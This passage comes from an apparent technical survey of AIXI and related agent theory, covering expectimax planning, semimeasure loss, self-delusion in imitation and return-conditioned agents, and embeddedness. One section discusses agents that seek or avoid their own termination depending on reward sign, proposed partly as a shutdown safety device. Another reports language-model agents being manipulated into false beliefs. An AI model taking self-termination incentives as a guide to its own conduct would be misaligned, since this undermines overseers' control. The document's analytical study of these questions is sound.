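A planner needs to know what would follow an action even if it will almost certainly not take that action. In a joint distribution over actions and percepts, an action that the agent never takes has probability zero, so the probability of a percept given that action is undefined. If actions are inputs instead, the environment gives percept probabilities for every action. This also prevents the agent from treating its own choices as evidence about the world. After each step, the weight of an environment is proportional to its prior weight times $\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$, so an environment gains weight only by predicting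 percepts well. Hutter mentions one alternative that he couldn't rule out, in which actions are random variables too, and it is the subject of the next section.

The universal mixture carries over with little change:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$$

The sum covers all lower-semicomputable chronological semimeasures. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), which introduced the agent, includes a way to convert general functions into such semimeasures, which makes it possible to list them. Dominance holds for every string of actions, and Solomonoff's error bound follows by the same proof, in which the actions are "pure spectators". But the bound applies only to predictions along the actions the agent takes, so it doesn't limit errors about actions the agent never tries.

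### The formula

Suppose the agent knows the true environment $\mu$ and will live for exactly $m$ steps. Hutter adds up the rewards here without discounting them. The best achievable value after a history is then

$$V^*(h_{<k}) = \max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \mu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)\,\big[r_k + V^*(h_{1:k})\big], \qquad V^*(h_{1:m}) = 0$$

This is the Bellman equation with a maximum over actions in place of a given policy's probabilities. Solving it starts at the last step and works backwards. The calculation is called expectimax because it works through a tree of possible futures, alternating between a maximum where the agent moves and an expectation where the environment moves.

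AIXI replaces $\mu$ with the universal mixture. Written out in full, its action at step $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) warns readers not to expect to grasp the full meaning of AIXI from its one-line formula. The formula is easier to read from the inside out.

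The innermost sum is over programs, for one fixed sequence of actions and percepts made up of the real history so far and an imagined future up to step $m$. It includes every program $q$ that prints exactly those percepts when given those actions as input. Programs that don't reproduce the real percepts so far are excluded, and this elimination is all the learning AIXI does. Each remaining program adds $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. As in Solomonoff's case, summing over programs gives essentially the same object as mixing environments.

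The total weight of these programs serves as the probability of the imagined future. A true conditional probability would be this weight divided by the total weight of all programs that fit the history so far. Hutter leaves out the divisor because it is the same for every action and so can't affect the choice.

The formula then multiplies this weight by the total reward $r_k + \cdots + r_m$ in the imagined future. The remaining sums and maximums form an expectimax calculation. The sum over $e_m$ averages over the last percept, the maximum over $a_m$ picks the best last action given everything that would have happened by then, and these two operations repeat for each earlier step back to the present. At the outermost level, $\arg\max$ returns the action instead of its value. The agent takes that action, receives a real percept and starts the calculation again.

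No computer can run AIXI, for reasons that go beyond the size of this tree and that belong with the optimality results.

### A safe action and a risky one

For example, an agent might have two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action always gives a reward of 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B. The programs that behave like A have a combined weight of 0.4, and those that behave like B have 0.6, after rescaling to sum to 1.

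With one step left, the risky action has an expected reward of $0.4 \cdot 1 + 0.6 \cdot 0 = 0.4$ and the safe action has 0.5, so the agent chooses the safe action. With two steps left, the risky action also reveals whether the agent is in A or B. If the reward is 1, the agent is in A and repeats the risky action. If the reward is 0, the agent is in B and switches to the safe action.

| First action | Total in A (weight 0.4) | Total in B (weight 0.6) | Expected total |
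|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1.0 |
| risky | 1 + 1 | 0 + 0.5 | 1.1 |

The agent now takes the risk, although its beliefs are the same as before and the first step still yields less reward on average. Many learning algorithms need a separate rule for when to explore, such as acting at random every so often. AIXI has no such rule. It values information exactly as much as the extra reward that information leads to later, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as implicitly settling the trade-off between exploring and exploiting.

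The example also shows why the maxima and sums must alternate in order of time. Taking all the maxima first would correspond to fixing both actions in advance, and the agent could then do no better than playing safe twice, for 1.0. Taking all the sums first would correspond to knowing the environment before choosing anything, which would give an expected $0.4 \cdot 2 + 0.6 \cdot 1 = 1.4$. Only the alternating order gives 1.1, the value for an agent that learns as it goes.

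With $n$ steps left and a weight of $w$ on A, trying the risky action is worthwhile if $w > 1/(n+1)$. With ten steps left, a weight of 10% is enough. But if the programs that behave like A are twenty bits longer than those that behave like B, their weight is about one in a million, and the risky action is worthwhile only with about a million steps left. Whether AIXI explores at all therefore depends on the prior and on the lifetime $m$.

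Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model, and letting $m$ grow without limit can be disastrous. In one of his examples, an agent that works $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days without reward can then take $l$ days of holiday, each with a reward of 1. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give an average reward of only about 2/3 per day. The longer the lifetime, the longer the best initial stretch of work, and an agent with an infinite lifetime works forever and receives no reward, even if it knows the environment perfectly. Geometric discounting avoids this problem, but its discount factor introduces another arbitrary time scale.

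### Prediction, games and search as special cases

AIXI should include the ordinary problems of artificial intelligence as special cases. Hutter describes each problem as an environment, checks that an agent that knows this environment solves the problem, and then replaces the known environment with the universal mixture. The check succeeds in all his cases, and most of the difficulties arise in the third step.

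In sequence prediction, the action is a guess at the next bit, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The agent needs no other observation, because it can work out the true bit from its guess and its reward. An agent that knows the source always guesses the more probable bit. It has no reason to plan ahead, since its guesses don't affect the string.

AIXI has no built-in assumption that its guesses don't affect the sequence. A pure predictor assumes that if 0 is wrong then 1 is right, but in AIXI's mixture the probabilities of a reward after guessing 0 and after guessing 1 needn't add up to 1. AIXI has to learn from experience that they do, so the proven guarantee is far weaker. For a deterministic string whose shortest program has $K$ bits, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about $K$ errors. Hutter can show only that each of AIXI's errors eliminates at least one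 program of about that length or shorter, which allows on the order of $2^K$ errors. For a 100-bit program, the bound rises from about 100 to about $10^{30}$. The proof also covers only an agent that looks one step ahead. Hutter suspects that the true number is proportional to $K$, since he couldn't construct a string on which AIXI does worse, but he admits that his arguments for this are weak.

In a two-player game such as chess, the action is the agent's move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward arrives at the end. If the agent knows that its opponent plays perfectly, each sum in expectimax has only one nonzero term, which corresponds to the reply that is worst for the agent. Expectimax then becomes minimax, the standard optimal strategy for such games, provided the agent looks ahead at least to the end of the game.

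An agent that has to learn the rules needs to play many games, because the result of each game comes too late to help it in that game. Hutter expects AIXI to lose at first, learn which moves are legal because illegal ones lose at once, then put off defeat for longer and longer, and eventually win by luck and discover what winning is. This is plausible but unproven. A result of win, loss or draw also carries at most 1.6 bits of information, so Hutter suggests that a teacher should grade individual moves in complicated games. But AIXI can detect and exploit an opponent's weaknesses, which minimax cannot do.

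Function minimisation means finding an input for which a function, such as the cost of a car design, has a low value. Each action is an input to try, and a lower value brings a higher reward. Greedy choice was good enough for prediction, but it fails here. Hutter's example is a function with two inputs, 0 and 1, whose values are whole numbers from 1 to 4, with all sixteen such functions equally likely. Suppose the agent tries input 0 and gets 2. Input 1 has an expected value of 2.5, so a greedy agent stays with input 0 forever and never finds out whether input 1 gives 1.

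By contrast, a planning agent that minimises the expected total explores when enough trials remain. If it tries input 1 once and then keeps the better of the two inputs, it expects 2.5 on the first trial and 1.75 on each later one. With three trials left, the expected total is 6, the same as for keeping its current input. With four left, exploring gives 7.75 and keeping the current input gives 8, so the agent explores. Hutter proves that the version of his agent built for function minimisation tries every input if there are finitely many inputs and the horizon is long enough.

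Recasting a search problem this way is sometimes pointless. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The function that gives each route's length is known, and the only difficulty is the amount of computation. An agent with unlimited computation checks every route internally and outputs the best one, so the reduction replaces a hard but computable problem with an incomputable one. Hutter calls this overkill. The reduction is more useful when the function is hidden, as with one person's taste in paintings.

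Supervised learning, in which a teacher shows worked examples, is the most encouraging case. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe which names belong to which objects. Rewards of 0 or 1 supply at most one bit each, so learning the names from rewards alone takes at least about 10,000 steps. If the observations also contain correct pairs of objects and names, the predictor can learn the relation from those pairs. The agent then only has to learn from the rewards that it should answer in the same way, which takes a small number of bits however complicated the relation is. Hutter's argument is informal, but the advantage of predicting the whole percept and not only the reward is real.

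### When the probabilities add up to less than one

Like Solomonoff's mixture, AIXI's includes programs that get stuck and never print another percept. After a history $h_{<t}$ and an action $a_t$, the missing probability is

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

A pure predictor can mostly ignore this quantity, called semimeasure loss, but an agent has to assign some value to futures in which no percept arrives.

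The two ways of writing AIXI above agree if another percept is certain to come, but they assign different values when the environment is a semimeasure, which allows the percepts to stop. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 now and the interaction then ends for certain before step $m$. The recursive equation gives this action a value of 1, but the one-line formula gives it 0, because no program prints percepts all the way to step $m$ and the innermost sum is therefore empty. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that the recursive form maximises expected reward when the environment is a semimeasure and the one-line form doesn't. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the recursive form is also easier to approximate, so it is the better definition on both counts.

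*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats a semimeasure as the distribution of a random string that may be finite or infinite, so the missing probability is the probability that the string ends. If the string is an agent's history, the agent ends with it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) accordingly defines an agent as dying at step $t$ if the environment doesn't produce the percept $e_t$. The paper proves that every policy has the same value as it would in an environment that never stops but sends the agent, with the same probability as death, into a state where every reward is 0 forever.

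Death is therefore worth 0, although no designer chose that number. This means that adding a constant to every reward can reverse the agent's preferences, whereas in ordinary decision theory it doesn't change the best policy. If an agent can earn 0.5 per step for ten more steps, living is worth 5. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −5, while dying is still worth 0. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. In Hutter's treatment of function minimisation, the reward is minus the function's value. If the values range from 1 to 4, every reward is negative, and an agent whose world model is a semimeasure would find stopping attractive. Using 5 minus the value as the reward would avoid the problem.

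AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death from experience, and in all of that experience it has survived. A risky environment can be compared with a safe copy that sends the same percepts but never stops. Every step the agent survives is at least as likely in the safe copy, so the odds can only shift towards it. After fifty steps that each carried a 10% risk of death, the odds in favour of the risky environment have fallen to about 0.5% of their starting value. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it follows tends to zero, however dangerous the path is. The estimate need not fall for actions AIXI avoids. An agent that always stays back from a cliff gets no evidence about the fall and may go on believing that it would be fatal.

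They tentatively suggest that designers could use the reward range as a safety device, because an agent with negative rewards would shut itself down once it was competent enough to find a way. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt the literal reading, because they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops printing may just be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions. The question became pressing for them because they wanted AIXI to maximise any continuous utility function of the history, not only a sum of rewards. A sum stops growing when the history ends, but a general utility function has no default value for a history that breaks off.

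They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of spreading the missing probability over possible continuations. The agent values a policy by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set. This value is a Choquet integral, a form of expectation that still works when probabilities are not additive. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, so the value is the same as when the missing probability is interpreted as death.

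In other cases the two readings can lead to different actions. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the interaction with no reward. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. The table compares always taking action 1 with always taking action 2, first for the original rewards and then after subtracting 1 or 2 from every reward. Wyeth and Hutter give the two death values in the first row and note that action 2 is worth more in the worst-case reading. The other figures follow from their definitions.

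| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Value if stopping is death | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2/3 | 1 and 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1/3 | 0 and 1/3 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 and 0 | −1 and −2/3 |

If stopping is death, the better action changes between the first and second rows, although the rewards differ only by a constant. In the worst-case reading, action 2 is better by 1/3 in every row, because adding a constant to all rewards shifts the worst continuation by the same amount. This removes the suicidal behaviour. But in the first row it favours action 2 on the questionable assumption that even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step. If the interaction really ends, the agent has chosen the worse action.

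Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Another option is to rescale the remaining predictions at each step to add up to 1, as Solomonoff proposed for his predictor. This roughly amounts to ignoring hypotheses that have stopped producing predictions. But there seems to be no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, let alone one that keeps the mixture lower semicomputable.

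## Choosing actions by predicting them

AIXI takes actions as inputs and never predicts them. The alternative that Hutter couldn't rule out is to treat actions as random variables, like everything else in the string. A designer records an expert at work, trains one model on the string of actions and observations, and lets the model act by sampling the next action from its predictions. This agent doesn't need rewards or a planner. For example, a model trained on recordings of a driver would steer by predicting what the driver would do next.

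This scheme has a fault that better prediction doesn't fix. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain that once a sampled action is added to the history, the model treats it as if the expert had chosen it, and so as evidence of whatever the expert knew. They call the resulting false inferences self-delusions.

### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize, $a$ the number of the box someone opens, and $o$ what that box contains. The expert knows $\theta$ and always opens the box with the prize, so $P(a \mid \theta)$ is 1 if $a = \theta$ and 0 otherwise. The recordings contain $a$ and $o$ but not $\theta$.

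A model of these recordings predicts the expert perfectly well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box probability 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 1}{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0} = 1,$$

so the model predicts a prize with certainty. This is correct, because the expert never opens the wrong box.

Now suppose the model chooses the box. It has no information about $\theta$, so it samples each box with probability 1/2, and this time it samples box 1. The history and the calculation are the same as before, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain after sampling box 2. But the model chose the box at random, so the true chance of a prize is 1/2.

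The remedy is to treat the agent's own choice as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so its value is no evidence about its usual causes. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler that runs for longer in some seasons than in others. Seeing that it ran for ten minutes tells you something about the season, while deciding to run it for ten minutes tells you nothing. To calculate the effect of an intervention, we write the joint probability with one factor for each variable given its direct causes, then delete the factor for the variable we set:

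$$P(\theta, a, o) = P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a) \quad\longrightarrow\quad P(\theta, o \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

Summing over $o$ gives $P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac12$. The chance of a prize is then $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12$, which is the correct value.

After the box is open, each treatment gives every arrangement $\theta$ a weight, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the posterior:

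| Treatment of the choice | Weight of $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Conditioning | $P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$ |
| Intervening | $P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)$ |

The weights under intervening and conditioning differ only in the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$. Suppose the agent opens box 1 and finds a frog. Treating the action as an intervention leads to the correct conclusion that the prize is in box 2. Conditioning on the action gives both arrangements a weight of zero, because the expert never opens a box with a frog in it, so the weights can't be normalized. A trained network would still output some prediction, but its training data doesn't determine what that prediction should be.

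AIXI uses the weights without that factor because its actions are inputs. Ortega and colleagues point out that control theory avoids the problem the same way, by leaving the controller out of the probabilistic model.

Deleting the right factor requires knowing what causes what. If someone always waited to see which box the agent picked and then put the prize in that box, the pick would determine where the prize is, so conditioning and intervening would both give probability 1.

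### Imitation as Thompson sampling

When the agent makes many choices, it should draw each one from the expert's policy, averaged over what the agent can legitimately infer about $\theta$:

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}) = \sum_\theta P(a_{t+1} \mid \theta, a_{1:t}, o_{1:t})\; P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t})$$

An easy way to sample from this sum is to draw one value of $\theta$ from the posterior and act as the expert would if that value were true. This is Thompson sampling, a rule for balancing exploration against exploitation. Ortega and colleagues derive it from the imitation problem and say that it converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions.

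They illustrate the difference with a row of five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert is a little careless and pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. We can work out how one pull changes the odds that the pulled arm is the best one, compared with any single other arm:

| Result of the pull | Own pull counted as evidence | Own pull treated as an intervention |
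|---|---|---|
| Pays | odds × 18 | odds × 3 |
| Pays nothing | odds × 2 | odds × 1/3 |

The payout alone multiplies the odds that the arm is the best by 3 if the arm pays and by 1/3 if it doesn't. An expert's decision to pull the arm would multiply them by a further 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the agent treats its own pulls as an expert's, even a pull that pays nothing doubles the odds (6 × 1/3 = 2), so the agent can keep growing more confident in a bad arm however rarely it pays.

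In three runs of twenty pulls each, the agent using conditioning settled on a wrong arm twice. In one of those runs, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times and won 5 times. With interventions, 14 of the last 15 pulls across three runs were on the best arm. Six runs are weak evidence by themselves, but the results are consistent with the odds.

Thompson sampling removes the delusion but doesn't make the agent optimal. In the earlier example of a safe and a risky action, an expert would take the risky action in environment A (weight 0.4) and the safe one in B. With one step left, an imitator takes the risky action 40% of the time and expects $0.4 \cdot 0.4 + 0.6 \cdot 0.5 = 0.46$, while AIXI takes the safe action and expects 0.5. The imitator also never looks inside a box, even if looking would reduce its reward only slightly, because an expert who knows where the prize is has no reason to look.

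### When conditioning is harmless

The delusion arises only when a hidden variable influenced the recorded actions and also affects what happens next. If the boxes carry labels that the agent can read, $\theta$ is part of the history, and conditioning on the choice gives the same predictions as intervening. The delusion also disappears if the expert always acted on a state that the agent can fully see. It shrinks when observations quickly reveal the task. For example, a screenshot usually shows which video game is running.

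DeepMind's Gato worked mostly under such favourable conditions. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained this single Transformer with 1.2 billion parameters on 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and a real robot arm. They turned images, text, joint angles and button presses into one sequence of tokens, but computed the log-loss only on text and recorded actions, so Gato didn't predict what it would see next. When it controlled a robot or played a game, it sampled an action, sent it to the environment and added it to the sequence in the same form as a recorded expert's action, so nothing marked the action as Gato's own.

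Different tasks can share the same controls and the same kind of observations, so Reed and colleagues usually started a test with a recording of an expert completing the task. This gave the network evidence about the task before its own actions entered the sequence. On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, Gato reached at least half of the expert's score, on a scale where a random policy scores zero. A successor, *RoboCat* (2023), used a similar network that also learned to predict camera images five steps ahead, which improved its performance.

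Language is a harder case because people write with knowledge that never appears in the text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model with no information about who wrote a research paper, which happens to sample the name Maxwell. In the training data, people who named an author usually knew who the author was, so the model continues as if Maxwell were known to have written the paper and adds more invented details.

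More recordings don't help, because every recording of the prize-and-frog expert ends with a prize, and so would every recording of someone who picks at random between two boxes that both contain prizes. An agent that picks its own box has to distinguish these two worlds, which isn't necessary for predicting the recordings.

Ortega and colleagues propose keeping the expert available during training, a scheme they call counterfactual teaching. The agent samples its own action, which goes into the history. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the training penalises the agent more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the expert's action. The agent samples its actions without access to $\theta$, so those actions carry no information about $\theta$ beyond what the history already contains, and the network learns not to treat them as evidence. The training applies the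 ordinary log-loss to observations.

This requires an expert who can answer in any situation the agent reaches. With recordings alone, training fails as soon as the agent's action differs from the recorded one, because the recording doesn't show what would have followed the agent's action. Switching to another recording that contains that action may mean switching to a different $\theta$. Ortega and colleagues left this problem open and suggest that a solution would need assumptions about what the hidden variables are.

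### Asking the model for a high return

A perfect imitator of mediocre players plays like a mediocre player. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, found a simple way to ask a sequence model for better play. They insert the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards still to come, before each step of a recording:

$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots$$

Here $s_t$ is the state or observation. The return-to-go is known in hindsight for every recording, so the network can learn to predict each action from the states and actions before it and the return that followed. To use the network as an agent, the operator replaces the first return-to-go with a target return. After each action, the program subtracts the reward from the target and has the network predict the next action.

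In one demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on random walks through a graph, where each step subtracted one point until the walker reached a goal. When given the highest return as a target, the model produced shortest paths. On nine standard data sets for simulated walking robots, it scored 74.7 on average, where 100 is expert level. The strongest conventional method in their comparison scored 63.9, and plain behaviour cloning scored 46.4. On four Atari games, the model roughly matched the conventional method in three, but in the fourth it scored 15 and the conventional method scored 104.

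Bayes' rule shows what the target does. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the policy that perfect training would produce as

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ is the policy that generated the recordings and $g$ is the target return. The policy shifts towards actions that were often followed by a return of exactly $g$. An action's average return doesn't appear in the formula.

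### When a high return was luck

Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The recordings contain each action half the time. Asking for a return of 10 gives

$$\pi(\text{gamble} \mid g{=}10) = \frac{0.5 \cdot 0.1}{0.5 \cdot 0.1 + 0.5 \cdot 0} = 1$$

The agent always gambles and earns 1 on average, when it could have 5 for certain. More data or a larger network would only bring the policy closer to this formula.

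Conditioning on a return of 10 amounts to assuming that the gamble wins. Ortega and colleagues see this as another form of self-delusion, because setting a goal is an action and provides no evidence about hidden facts of the world, such as how the gamble will turn out.

A target of 5 would fix this example, but choosing it requires knowing that 5 is the best achievable average, and sometimes no target works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct such a case, which we illustrate with our own numbers. A good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9, and a bad one gives a return of 1 with probability 0.1. Otherwise the return is 0. The recorded players chose the good action only 10% of the time. Recordings with the good action and a return of 1 therefore make up $0.1 \cdot 0.9 = 0.09$ of the data, and those with the bad action and a return of 1 make up $0.9 \cdot 0.1 = 0.09$. Given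 a target of 1, the agent picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, while always picking the good action would average 0.9. The only other target in the data is 0, which gives a worse result.

They also prove a guarantee. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, an episode lasts $H$ steps, and each step departs from a fixed deterministic rule with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If a fraction of at least $\alpha$ of the recordings from each starting state reached the target, and the target falls by each reward received, the agent's average return falls short of the target by at most

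$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

In a fully deterministic environment the shortfall is zero, so an agent conditioned on the best achievable return gets it. But the guarantee weakens quickly as randomness increases. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten steps, the bound on the shortfall is 12, more than the highest possible return of 10.

Even in a deterministic environment, return conditioning needs recordings of complete successes. Suppose every recording from A passes through B and then fails, while every recording from C passes through B and reaches the goal. An agent at A should go to B and then continue like the recordings from C. Methods based on the Bellman equation can find this route because they value B regardless of how the agent got there. Return conditioning has no success from A to imitate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that it can't join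 recordings in this way in general, even with unlimited data, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this as the central limitation of the approach. In another of their deterministic examples, learning a policy better than the recorded one takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ recordings for $H$ steps, or ten billion for 20 steps.

Douglas and colleagues found a related problem that comes from the agent's own future choices. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins with probability 1/2, and starting with a diamond but picking a heart later loses. Players who choose at random win 1/4 of the time after a first diamond and 1/2 of the time after a first heart, so a model of these players, conditioned on winning, starts with a diamond only 1/3 of the time. A diamond is the better start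 for the conditioned model, because it would always play two more and win. It still starts with a heart 2/3 of the time because the random players usually didn't follow a first diamond with two more.

### Repairs and what they need

One repair is to condition on something that luck can't affect. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove that an agent trained with unlimited data reliably achieves a goal $z$ exactly when knowing that a recording achieved $z$ doesn't change the predicted states:

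$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

A return of 10 from the gamble fails this test because it reveals that the gamble won. The proposed method, ESPER, sorts recordings into groups that don't reveal such outcomes, then labels each recording with its group's average return. In the gambling example, the gambles would form one group labelled 1, and the safe actions would form another labelled 5. An agent with a target of 5 then plays safe, and the highest label is now a sensible target.

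ESPER has to learn the groups. One network assigns recordings to groups, and a second tries to predict the next state using the group. The first network is penalised whenever knowing the group improves the prediction. Paster and colleagues tested the method on three games of chance, with scores scaled so that the best possible average is 1. CQL is a conventional method that learns values from recordings.

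| Game | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random element in the opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The theorem applies only when the grouping is perfectly independent of luck, and a learned grouping may still depend on it to some degree. The labels are also averages over what the recorded players did, so a good opening that those players usually wasted still gets too low a label.

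The other fix is to retrain the model on its own play. Douglas and colleagues study a loop in which the agent plays, trains on the episodes that succeeded, and repeats. In the card game, the probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, because the odds double each round. They prove that the loop converges to an optimal policy if the environment is a finite MDP, episodes have a fixed length, success is all-or-nothing, and the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

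The action the loop converges to depends on the either-or goal. If "success" means a return of 10, the loop converges to the gamble, which is the best way to get exactly 10. A designer could instead turn the return into a probability of success, so that a return of 5 counts as a success half the time and a return of 10 always does. The safe action then succeeds with probability 0.5 and the gamble with probability 0.1. If the agent starts out equally likely to choose either action, it chooses the safe one with probability 5/6 after one round and 25/26 after two.

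### What trained models do with their own output

Language models base their predictions on their earlier output, including its mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of the models with 4 to 32 billion parameters made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

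To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an inherited wrong total didn't count as a new mistake. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history but were still less accurate when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and also report it in more realistic tests of language-model agents.

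This differs slightly from the prize-and-frog problem because the prompt contains everything needed for the right answer. The hidden variable is more likely to be the kind of author who wrote the text. Someone who has made ten mistakes in a sum will probably make an eleventh, and a model trained to continue text has learned to predict it. The effect also depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter that the model wrote down and increased by one at each step remained reliable where the running sum had failed.

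In groups of agents, one agent's guess can become another's evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents given true but incomplete fragments filled the gaps with relationships they inferred, and could then accept these as established facts. Acceptance stayed above 50% after majority votes or a review of the same evidence. Neither step adds information about the inferred relationship, so agreement among the agents shouldn't raise anyone's confidence in it. However, the experiments don't isolate the mechanism that Ortega's group described, and agents responded similarly when the evidence did support the conclusion.

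Whether training by interaction removes the fault depends on where the feedback comes from. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's own text to its training data only confirms its delusions. Douglas's group also retrained a model on its own actions, but the environment supplied the outcomes. They used a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of the last five changed each time, and the recorded experts knew the code. The trained model guessed those five settings and then predicted that the lock would open. Retraining on games that included its failures removed most of this false confidence, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still didn't know the code.

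The evidence for language models is encouraging but incomplete. Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning had trained these models to reach correct answers, which may have weakened their tendency to continue a text in the same vein. But the models also worked without their reasoning from earlier turns and didn't refer to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier history reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models too, with no further training, so the experiment doesn't establish that reinforcement learning was the cause.

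## The boundary between agent and world

An agent can treat its actions as inputs or predict them like any other symbol, but either way the theory so far has placed the agent outside the world it acts on. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't suppose that the game is simulating them. They call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances.

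The dualist assumption has three parts:

1. The environment affects the agent only through percepts.
2. The agent affects the environment only through actions.
3. Nothing that happens can alter the agent's policy.

The formula for the probability of a history multiplies the probabilities that the policy $\pi$ and the environment $\nu$ give to its symbols. It relies on all three parts. Each action depends on the environment only through the percepts in the history, each percept depends on the agent only through the actions, and the same function $\pi$ supplies every action. The agent can still learn, because $\pi$ may respond differently as the history grows, but nothing that happens can replace $\pi$ with another function.

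A heater controller in a real room violates all three parts. A voltage spike can flip a bit in its memory without showing up in any percept. Heat from its processor warms the temperature sensor whatever the action bit is, and a technician can install new software.

If an agent remembers its whole history correctly, some deterministic policy is always optimal. But *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) shows that in certain environments that can modify the agent's memory, only truly random behaviour is optimal.

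### Damage to the agent's own hardware

Critics of AIXI often imagine a robot that runs it and could drop an anvil on its own processor. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and a fictional defender, Rob Bensinger argues that the robot wouldn't know to avoid this. It may correctly predict what its camera will show as the anvil falls, but it always expects its later actions to come from the same calculation, working on intact memories. It might even expect a smashed camera to give it a clearer view.

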